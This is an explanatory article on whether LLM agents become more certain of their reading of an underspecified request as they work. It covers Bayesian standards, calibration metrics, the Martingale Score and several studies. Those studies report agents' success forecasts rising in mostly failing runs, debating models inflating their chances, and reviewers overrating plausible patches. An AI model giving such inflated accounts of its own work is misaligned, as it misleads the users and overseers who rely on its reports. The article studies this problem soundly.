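# Do AI agents grow more certain of their reading of a task as they work?

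## What does it mean for an agent to become more certain of its reading?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task in steps. It reads the request, takes an action such as searching a folder or querying a database, reads the result, and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People tend to assign work to an agent as they would to a colleague, in a sentence or two that leaves a lot unsaid. The agent has to interpret the request before it can do anything useful, and the interpretation it acts on is its reading. The question is whether the agent becomes more certain of that reading as it does more work based on it.

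An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for the complete record of one attempt. The context is the text the model can see when it produces its next output, including its own earlier output. The two are nearly the same on a short task but differ on a long one, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the software around it may replace older history with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. For example, an agent might note at its second step that it is making an assumption, then thirty steps later be working from a summary that includes the results but omits that note.

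A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent needs in order to know what the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the information available to the agent does not determine a single interpretation. By that definition, the same words can be underspecified in an empty folder and clear in one that holds the company handbook. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of deliberately incomplete tasks for agents, gives everyday examples such as "Use the latest dataset", which doesn't specify which dataset or where it is stored. It uses "underspecified" only for requests that nobody could carry out without the missing fact, and "semantic ambiguity" for cases where each of several readings would give a complete answer. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another such test, distinguishes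 wording that allows several readings from a requirement that is missing, but counts both as underspecification. The broad sense is more useful here because in both cases the agent acts on a reading that the request did not fix.

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent for a report of revenue by quarter. The agent finds a date on every sale in the sales database and groups the sales into January to March, April to June and so on. Thirty actions later, it has tables, charts and a written summary. But the manager meant fiscal quarters, and the company's fiscal year starts on 1 February, so every quarterly total is wrong. This example is adapted from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of when clarification helps. The manager was not careless, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under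 Limited Interaction*, 2026), and in a finance department "quarter" may always mean a fiscal quarter.

### Settling early, growing surer, doing harm

Three claims here need separate evidence: that the agent quickly assumed "quarters" meant calendar quarters, that it grew more certain of this reading as it produced more tables, and that it delivered a bad report as a result.

Early commitment means settling on one reading before the available evidence justifies it, and it can happen without any rise in confidence. Suppose the agent writes its first query by calendar quarter and never reconsiders, but if asked at any point from step 3 to step 30, it would put the chance that the user meant calendar quarters at 70%. Confidence can also rise a great deal in an agent that doesn't commit early. A more careful agent might keep both a calendar version and a fiscal version, read old reports on the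 shared drive, and go from 50% to 90% in favour of fiscal quarters over the run.

Whether this growing certainty does harm depends on facts outside the agent. If the fiscal year starts on 1 January, an agent can assume calendar quarters immediately, grow more certain with every query, and still produce a correct report, because calendar and fiscal quarters cover the same months. If it starts in July, the agent groups the months correctly and gets only the labels wrong. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latent ambiguity" for different readings that lead to the same immediate answer. Its example is the tallest building in the world, which may be the same building whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The difference can still matter later, if a follow-up question has a different answer under each reading.

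Pu and colleagues test whether a gap matters by removing a detail from a task, letting agents attempt it several times, and comparing the end states. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed but the end states differ, and benign if the agent still reliably succeeds. (They set aside cases where the removal created a new, valid task.) These labels describe results, and an agent can succeed despite a benign gap with any level of confidence.

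An agent can also deliver a bad report without committing early or growing more confident. If it is evenly split between the two readings at its last step, it still has to deliver something, and may deliver the wrong version. Even when an agent settled early, grew more certain and failed, its certainty caused the failure only if a less certain agent would have acted differently, such as by opening the handbook or asking the manager. With no handbook and nobody to ask, an agent that is 55% confident in its reading might well send the same tables as one that is 95% confident.

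A term for growing certainty can assume that the certainty is harmful. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) use "premature commitment" only for cases where settling early on a reading prevents useful revision. The word "worse" also needs care. Huang and colleagues score task completion separately from compliance with the task's constraints, since an agent can produce the required file but break a rule about which data it may open. A firmly held misreading could lower one score without affecting the other.

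### Confidence in the reading, confidence of success

"The user means calendar quarters" and "my report will be accepted" are different propositions, and an agent can change its estimate of one without touching the other. The arithmetic is short. Write R for "the reading is right" and S for "the work succeeds":

$$P(S) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(S \mid \text{not } R)$$

Suppose that at step 5 the agent gives its calendar reading a 60% chance of being right. It expects to finish a good report with probability 0.7 if the reading is right, and sees a 0.05 chance that the manager accepts the report even if the reading is wrong. Its confidence of success is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.44. By step 30 the queries have run and the totals add up, so the agent raises its estimate of finishing a good report from 0.7 to 0.95. Its confidence of success rises 15 percentage points to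 0.59, though it is still as unsure about the quarters as before. Confidence of success can also fall while confidence in the reading rises. If old reports raise the agent's confidence in the reading to 0.9, but a corrupted table lowers the chance of a good report to 0.4, its confidence of success falls to about 0.37.

An agent may raise its estimate of success only because it has finished the hard part of the work, so a rising estimate does not show that the agent is growing more certain of its reading.

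Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, builds a separation of this kind into the prompt. At each step the agent reports two numbers. Action confidence is its confidence that the chosen action moves the task forward, given its current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty runs from 0 (the goal is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). With a single number, we couldn't tell why an agent shopping for a shirt was hesitating. It may hesitate because the shop stocks many similar shirts, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the user never mentioned a size, in which case it should ask. Because action confidence depends on the agent's current understanding, an agent that has misread the manager can properly report 0.95 when its next query is the right one for calendar quarters. Request uncertainty is not quite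 confidence in the reading either. An agent might judge that the request says too little and still be nearly sure, from what it knows of finance departments, which quarters the manager has in mind.

A more direct measure assigns probabilities to the readings themselves. Nahum and colleagues prompt a model to write clarified versions of an input, group the versions that mean the same thing, and treat each group's share of the versions as the probability of that reading. For the manager's request, ten clarified versions might include six for calendar quarters, three for fiscal quarters and one for rolling three-month periods. The entropy of that distribution, a standard measure of spread, is about 1.3 bits, and it would be zero if all ten agreed. Optionally, the model can also be asked how plausible each reading is, because how often it generates a reading is only a rough guide to that reading's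 likelihood. Nahum and colleagues designed this method for single inputs such as questions. Repeating it at steps 5 and 30 of an agent's run would come close to measuring whether the agent grows more certain, but it would still describe the readings the model can generate, and the agent's queries may follow a different one.

### Four instruments

The simplest way to measure an agent's certainty is to ask the agent for it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, prompt the model after every tool call for the probability that it will succeed within its budget of 70 calls. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent attach a number from 0 to 100 to each action, also as a forecast of whether the whole attempt will succeed. It rejects the more obvious question of whether the current step is correct, because a long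 task allows many valid routes and several actions may be fine at the same point. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also ask for the "probability that I succeed", but they ask a separate agent that runs on the same model and inspects the work. This difference matters because, if an agent becomes more certain by doing the work, a reviewer that only reads the record may not show the effect.

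An agent's stated confidence is text it generates, like the rest of its output. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that such numbers can be accurate on average over many cases without representing the model's internal state in any particular one. Asking an agent how confident it is can also change its confidence. Among the designs Matsnev compares, one keeps each confidence report in the agent's context and another discards it. If an agent can see that it gave 80% at step 10, its estimate at step 11 is not independent.

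Token probabilities offer a way to estimate an agent's certainty without asking it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages the probabilities of all the tokens an agent produced during a run, except those in the final submission step, and fits a curve that converts the average into a chance of success. But a high probability may not reflect certainty about the task. Once the agent has written a query that groups sales by calendar quarter, the heading "January to March" in the next table is almost inevitable, so its high probability gives no new evidence of what the manager meant. "Q1" and "first quarter" may also split the probability between them, though they mean the same thing. *Position* (2025), which calls for a rethink of uncertainty in agents, asks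 researchers to separate doubt about the task from the other kinds of doubt mixed into these numbers. A plain average also discards the order of the steps, so it cannot show whether certainty grew during the run. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a more detailed method in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, uses 48 features of the sequence, including separate statistics for the first and last steps. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities.

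Another sign of certainty is behaviour, such as whether the agent asks a question or revises its reading when it meets contrary evidence. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to incomplete queries into those that ask a clarifying question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no recognition of the gap. This is useful because it records what the user actually gets, but it is a coarse measure of confidence. In Matsnev's design, the agent asks whenever its request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, so someone who sees only whether it asks can tell whether the uncertainty reached the threshold, but not how far above or below it was. An agent may also stay silent because it has no means of asking. Silence is the hardest response to interpret. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes models that implicitly commit to one interpretation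 without acknowledging the alternatives, and a calendar-quarter report looks the same to the user whether the agent never thought of fiscal quarters or considered and dismissed them.

The last method uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text, which encode what it has read and is about to write. Mehta and Datta run an agent on the same question ten times with some randomness and take the hidden state at the end of a given step in each run. They then calculate the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, which measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. High similarity means the runs have converged by that step, but ten runs that all misread the manager can be as similar as ten that understood. The runs may also be similar because they have all retrieved the same sales table. Because the method compares separate runs,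 it can't show a single agent becoming surer or changing its mind. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems.

### Scoring the numbers

The probabilities an agent gives can be bad in two separate ways. Suppose it writes ten reports and states the probability that the manager will accept each one.

| Stated probability | Reports | Accepted | Rejected |
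|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both define overconfidence as average stated confidence minus the actual success rate. Here the agent's average stated confidence is 0.8 and the manager accepted four in ten reports, a success rate of 0.4, so the agent is overconfident by 0.4.

Calibration is stricter because it requires confidence to match the success rate at every level. An agent should succeed nine times in ten when it reports 0.9, and seven times in ten when it reports 0.7. Subtracting 0.4 from every estimate brings the average gap to zero, but the agent succeeds 60% of the time when the adjusted estimate is 0.5 and 20% of the time when it is 0.3, so each group is still off by 0.1. The expected calibration error, which is the average of the absolute gaps weighted by group size, falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

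AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probabilities rank successes above failures, regardless of their overall level. It is the share of pairs of one accepted and one rejected report in which the accepted report has the higher probability, with ties counting as half. The table has 4 accepted and 6 rejected reports, which make 24 pairs. The accepted report scores higher in 12, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0. Subtracting 0.4 from every probability doesn't change the AUROC. An agent that answered 0.4 for every report would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Lin and colleagues also point out that always guessing the base rate is calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which report to check.

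The same scores work for readings if someone knows what the user intended. Experimenters can arrange this. For example, Huang and colleagues start from a complete task, make one kind of information vague or delete it, and keep the original task as the answer key.

A claim about change over time also requires scores from separate points in the run. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time might give an average estimate of 0.2 at step 5 and 0.6 at step 30. Pooling its estimates would show no overconfidence and hide the change from too low to too high. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration for a trajectory separately at each checkpoint. They also note that the set of runs changes along the way, since only the longer ones reach step 30. Average confidence can therefore rise or fall with step number because the easy tasks have finished, even if no agent has changed its estimate.

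## When is growing confidence justified?

An agent may have good reason to grow surer of its reading of a task if it has learned something while working, for example by opening the company handbook. If it has learned nothing over thirty steps, it has no reason to be surer than when it started. Bayesian probability, the theory of how to revise probabilities as evidence arrives, gives a standard for telling these cases apart.

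Take the finance manager who asked for revenue by quarter. Before opening any files, the agent gives calendar quarters a probability of 0.6 and fiscal quarters 0.4. It is about to open last year's report, which may hold a clue, such as a chart labelled "January to March". Suppose the clue appears with probability 0.8 if the manager means calendar quarters and 0.2 if not. The agent should then expect to see it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56. Bayes' rule gives the probability of calendar quarters in each case:

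$$P(\text{calendar} \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.857 \qquad P(\text{calendar} \mid \text{no clue}) = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.273$$

| | Chance of this outcome | Calendar | Fiscal | Leading reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 0.56 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| No clue | 0.44 | 0.273 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Weighted average | | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

On average, the probability of calendar quarters is still 0.6 at the end. This is an example of the martingale property: a reading's expected probability after new evidence equals its current probability. If the agent expected the report to raise the probability to 0.7 on average, it would already have grounds for 0.7 and should adopt that probability now.

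In the last column, by contrast, the agent can expect its confidence in whichever reading then leads to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but only because it would switch to fiscal quarters in 44% of cases. So an agent's confidence in its current best guess can justifiably rise on average, even though its confidence in the reading it first adopted should not. A study that records only agents' confidence in their current reading cannot separate these two kinds of increase.

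The choice of runs in a study also affects how confidence appears to change. If the manager means calendar quarters, the agent's probability for that reading rises to 0.74 on average, and if not, it falls to 0.39. A study of only successful reports would therefore show growing confidence in the calendar-quarter reading, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whether updating is rational without knowing what the evidence was. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and in the quarters example both are about 0.084. Suppose an agent's confidence climbs from 0.6 to 0.95 in 35 steps of one percentage point. Its uncertainty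 falls by 0.19 but its movement is only 0.0035. That looks suspicious, but a single run like this doesn't prove the agent is updating irrationally, because a Bayesian's confidence can also climb slowly for as long as no bad news arrives.

Comparing many runs should reveal unjustified confidence. If agents start with 0.6 confidence in a reading and every run ends at either 0.95 or 0, about 63% of runs should end at 0.95 and the other 37% should abandon the reading. If 90% end at 0.95, either the initial 0.6 was too low or the agents became more confident than their evidence justified.

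Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that a rational thinker can sometimes predict which way its opinion will move, if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to respond to it. One of his examples is a word puzzle with missing letters. Someone who finds a solution knows that one exists. Someone who finds none can't tell whether the puzzle is impossible or they missed the answer, so their confidence that a solution exists should stay near 50%. Because the possible rise in confidence is large and the possible fall is small, confidence rises slightly on average. An agent that searches a messy shared drive for proof that calendar quarters are meant is in a similar position. A reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, defends the standard Bayesian view, under which a failed search must lower confidence by enough to balance the possible rise. Even if Dorst is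 right, his argument covers only searches that could turn something up and that the thinker expects to improve its accuracy, so it doesn't justify an agent becoming more confident by formatting tables.

### Tables, thoughts and silence

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the reading is right divided by its probability if the reading is wrong. The clue in last year's report has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Suppose the agent instead writes a query that groups sales from January to March, and the database returns that table. The same query would have returned the same table if the manager meant fiscal quarters, so the ratio is 1. The agent's confidence in its reading should stay at 0.6 however many such tables it gets, though its confidence of success may rise.

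*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model that learns by imitation could become certain without evidence. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. Later the model has to choose for itself, without the expert's knowledge, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, even though the probability is still one half.

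The mathematical difference is a single factor. Write r for a reading, a for an action and o for what the agent observes afterwards:

$$P(r \mid a, o) \propto P(r)\,P(a \mid r)\,P(o \mid r, a) \qquad P(r \mid do(a), o) \propto P(r)\,P(o \mid r, a)$$

The formula on the left applies when whoever chose the action knew the right reading. The formula on the right drops the factor P(a | r) and applies when the agent chose the action without knowing the right reading. The notation do(a) marks such an action.

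This matters for language models because they learn from text by people who mostly knew what their own task was. An analyst who writes a calendar-quarter query has usually settled what the manager wants. Suppose analysts write that query in 95% of cases where it is right and 5% of cases where it is wrong. An agent that mistook its own guess for an analyst's work would then raise its confidence in the calendar-quarter reading from 0.6 to about 0.97. This mistake can do damage when a request leaves out a fact the agent needs, but it could not arise if the manager had written "by fiscal quarter". Ortega and colleagues' argument is theoretical and does not establish that today's agents make this mistake, though Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *From Drift to Coherence* that a small model's answer probabilities drifted over its first few repeated answers to one question.

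Ortega and colleagues write that one can't learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects". For example, if the calendar totals match a figure in the manager's last presentation, or the query fails because the database stores only fiscal quarters, the agent has learned something about what the manager probably meant.

In a long task, the agent may see its calendar tables after compaction without the reasons behind them. The tables are then indirect evidence, since an earlier step may have chosen calendar quarters after reading something useful. But they justify no more confidence than that choice did. If it was a guess with a 60% chance of being right, the tables justify 60% confidence.

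Thinking can also fail to justify more confidence. According to *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), once someone has fully specified the possible accounts of the world and given them probabilities, merely contemplating future outcomes adds no information and should not change those probabilities. Real agents have not worked out everything their information implies, so further thought can change their minds for good reasons. For example, an agent might recall halfway through that retailers often start their fiscal year in February. But it should not be able to predict that thinking will favour the reading it already holds.

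A user's silence can be evidence that the agent's reading is right, though it is usually weak. Suppose the agent posts a note that it is using calendar quarters and hears nothing. If there is a 20% chance that the manager reads the note, and the manager would certainly object to a wrong reading and stay quiet about a right one, then silence has probability 1 if the reading is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. The agent's confidence should rise from 0.6 to 0.65. An objection had only an 8% chance of happening, but it would have lowered that confidence to zero. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that a low probability of strong evidence in one direction is balanced by a high probability of weak evidence in the other.

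If there is a 90% chance that the manager reads the note, silence would justify a confidence of 0.94. If the agent never disclosed its assumption, silence justifies no change. The effect of repeated silence depends on whether the manager's chances of reading each note are independent. If the manager has a separate 20% chance of reading each of ten notes, ten silences take the agent to 0.93. If the manager is either following along all day or in meetings all day, the later silences add nothing to the first, and the agent should still be at 0.65. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people often overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

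### The Martingale Score

Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believed. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure it by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. They take the model's probability of "yes" before and after some reasoning, on many questions, and fit a straight line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

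Here Δb is the change in belief, ε is the part of that change the line doesn't explain, and the slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's slope is zero on average. With a slope of 0.1, the predicted change for a belief that starts at 0.8 is 0.06 higher than for one that starts at 0.2. Positive scores indicate entrenchment, and negative scores indicate that the model gives up its opinions too readily.

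He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether to accept papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers tested the models with no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), with one that urged the model to doubt its opinions, and with one that told it to argue only for what it already believed.

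With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain, and statistically significant in 48 of those. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputed opinions. These scores are small, but each applies to a single step of reasoning and can compound. At 0.037 per step, a belief that starts 10 percentage points above the level at which the line predicts no change would be about 14 points above it after ten steps. Debate reduced entrenchment, and in forecasting it left no slope distinguishable from zero. The prompt urging self-doubt barely helped, with an average score of 0.072 against 0.075 for no prompt.

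The three negative scores are odd because they all came from paper decisions under the prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, where one would expect the most entrenchment. This may be partly because a model that starts out nearly certain has little room to become more certain.

He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with forecasting accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, their fitted line gives a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and worse than 0.25 at 0.04. The relationship held when they controlled for the model and the prompt. They did not find it for paper acceptance decisions, which they suspect are too noisy to serve as a ground truth.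 Even in forecasting, this is a correlation between setups. A prompt that forbids a model to mention the opposing view could damage its forecasts in several ways, and entrenchment is only one of them.

This work measured beliefs about the answers to clearly stated questions, not confidence in the reading of a request. He and colleagues studied how those beliefs changed through the model's own reasoning and left the effect of new external evidence to future work. An agent working on a task reasons and receives new evidence at the same time.

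*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in models that do receive new evidence. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds, seeing the results after each. Their beliefs about the best ingredients shifted too much in response to the data, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones. So language models don't always become entrenched. Entrenchment may be strongest when a model has only its own reasoning to go on, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't settle that.

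### Where the score can mislead

Akke and colleagues also found that the score itself is flawed, because errors in measuring the starting belief push the slope down. Suppose an agent's belief stays at 0.6, but the first measurement comes out as 0.7 and the second as 0.6. The belief appears to have started high and fallen. If the first measurement had been 0.5, it would appear to have started low and risen. Over many questions, such errors make a steady agent look as if it overreacts. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent scored −0.035, nearly as far from zero as the average forecasting score in He and colleagues' study. After Akke and colleagues corrected for the measurement errors, it scored +0.002.

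Noise of this kind would make He and colleagues' scores too low, so it can't explain why they are positive. But the correction assumes that the error in one measurement is unrelated to the error in the next. He and colleagues had a judge model fill in the beliefs for a whole chain of reasoning at once, so its errors may well carry over from step to step.

The Martingale Score misses a uniform rise in confidence, which is a more serious problem for the question of early readings. If every agent becomes 10 points more confident, whatever its starting point, the slope is zero and the whole change appears in the intercept, β₀. The score reports only the slope, although the proof by He and colleagues shows that a Bayesian's intercept should also be zero.

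In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models debate each other and privately estimate their chances of winning, a measure of confidence in success. The average estimate rose from 72.9% in the opening round to 83.3% in the last. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chances were exactly even, it still rose from 50% to 57.1%. These rises cannot be justified, because only one side can win and the average over both sides should therefore not increase. The simplest check on an agent's confidence in its reading of a task is similar. It is to record the probability the agent gives to the reading it adopted first, and see whether the average over many tasks rises as the agent works.

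Either check can raise a false alarm if the agent's opening estimates are too close to 0.5. Suppose calendar quarters are right in 90% of the tasks where the agent gives them 0.6, and wrong in 90% of the tasks where it gives them 0.4. With clues as strong as the one in last year's report, an agent that applied Bayes' rule correctly would raise its estimate to 0.71 on average in the first group and lower it to 0.29 in the second. The slope would be about 1, an enormous Martingale Score, even though the agent updated correctly. The accuracy comparison by He and colleagues offers some protection against this error, because moving away from overly cautious estimates should improve forecasts, and the setups with higher scores had worse forecasts.

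Passing the test does not guarantee that an agent's confidence is well founded either. An agent that stays at 0.6 whatever it reads passes, because its slope and intercept are both zero. More generally, Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian beliefs but does not ensure calibration.

Finally, the Martingale Score may reflect the judge's beliefs rather than those of the model being tested. He et al. used GPT-4o as the judge and instructed it to give the probability that it would itself assign, as an independent observer, after reading each step. A one-sided argument could make the judge steadily more confident even if the model that wrote it was no surer at the end than at the beginning. Two people who rated about twenty problems each agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they followed the same instructions, so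 they too were reporting their own opinions.

Asking the model directly might not solve this. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' internal beliefs followed Bayesian updating more closely during the early rounds than their stated beliefs did.

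## Does agents' stated confidence rise as they work?

Researchers have asked agents, or other copies of the same models, for a probability at several points in a run. The average rose in some studies and fell in others. Most of these probabilities were forecasts of success, such as the chance of fixing a bug by the end of the run. None was the probability that the agent had read the request correctly, so a rising forecast is only indirect evidence that an agent has grown more certain of its reading.

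### The agent's own forecasts

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project by editing the code. Five models came from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it ran with and without reasoning. The agent had to forecast its success after each of up to 70 tool calls. The researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than a successful fix, which should have discouraged exaggeration.

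The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task, but for most models they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The models that used reasoning did no better than the others.

When an agent submitted its fix early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the seventieth call. The averages at calls 5 and 50 therefore cover the same tasks, so the rise can't come from tasks dropping out. By the martingale property, a Bayesian agent's average forecast over a fixed set of tasks should stay roughly level unless it started too low, and these agents were already too confident at the start.

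Some of the added confidence did follow the evidence. The Sonnet models gained confidence faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Their AUROC therefore improved in the early steps, then fell below its starting value as their confidence in the failing runs caught up. For example, an agent might reach 90% confidence by call 10 on a bug it can fix, but not until call 40 on one it can't.

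Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that these models can lower their estimates after learning that they failed. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row and told it the result of each one it accepted. The model earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code, and the tasks were chosen so that it could solve half of them. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and made more money, mainly by declining more contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. An agent in the middle of a long task rarely gets feedback as clear as these models received.

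The contract results are also some reason to take stated confidence seriously, because the models almost always accepted a contract when their estimate was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. But Barkan and colleagues showed this for the choice of whether to start a short task, and an agent deciding whether to reconsider a reading halfway through a long one may behave differently.

Lin and colleagues also asked agents to forecast their chance of success at every step, including on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a budget of 50 steps. Llama-3.1-8B completed 32% of its runs. Its average forecast was too high by 0.30 over the first ten steps and by 0.83 over the last ten. These gaps alone show that its confidence rose, because the early forecasts averaged at most about 0.62 (the gap plus the success rate) and the late ones at least 0.83. Since a forecast cannot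 exceed 1, at most 17% of the runs that reached those last steps succeeded, so the agent had become surer in runs that were mostly failing. Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast went from 0.12 too low to 0.42 too high.

Growing overconfidence doesn't always mean growing confidence, however. Lin and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article:

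| Step | Runs reaching it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 |

The forecast rises between the first two steps because it started too low, and this brings it close to the true success rate. It overshoots that rate at step 3. After that the forecast falls, but overconfidence keeps growing because most of the successful runs have ended and the remaining ones usually fail. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent grew surer throughout.

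Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest closed model in these studies, meaning one that its developer doesn't release for download. Lin and colleagues ran it on the same HotpotQA questions in August 2026. It answered more of them correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but was more overconfident, by 0.25 in the early steps and 0.61 in the late ones, though the late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. The result is still useful because it shows that a stronger model didn't remove the problem, and the other closed models in this section are about a year old or older.

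### Forecasts by a second copy of the model

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require larger code changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. They then asked a separate copy of each model, which could read files but not run tests, to estimate the chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
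|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Estimate before the work began | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| After 25% of the run | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| After 50% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| After 75% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Review of the finished patch | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Review with a bug-finding prompt | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The reviewer's average estimate fell to 0.17 during the run, then rose again to 0.61 once the reviewer saw a finished patch (the code changes the agent submits). A well-calibrated reviewer's estimates would average 0.27 at every point, because 27% of Claude's runs succeed. The first part of the fall corrected an estimate that had started too high, but the average then dropped too low and ended too high.

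The reviewers' doubt was also almost useless for telling successful runs from failed ones. Their average estimates for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's reviewers lost more confidence in runs that went on to succeed (0.46) than in runs that failed (0.38), and their AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so some reviewers did get better at telling the runs apart as they watched, but with as few as 22 successes per model, these figures are imprecise.

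In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the reviewer gave it a 45% chance of success because it would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, and had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. Consistent with this, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the patches did for all three models, though none of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

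The missing piece here was a technical fact, so this is not quite a misread request. But a reviewer of the quarterly revenue report could make the same kind of mistake by checking that the totals add up without asking whether the report covers the right quarters.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate, which reduced overconfidence by 12 to 15 percentage points. Another patch that failed was meant to make a library website return a new kind of book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

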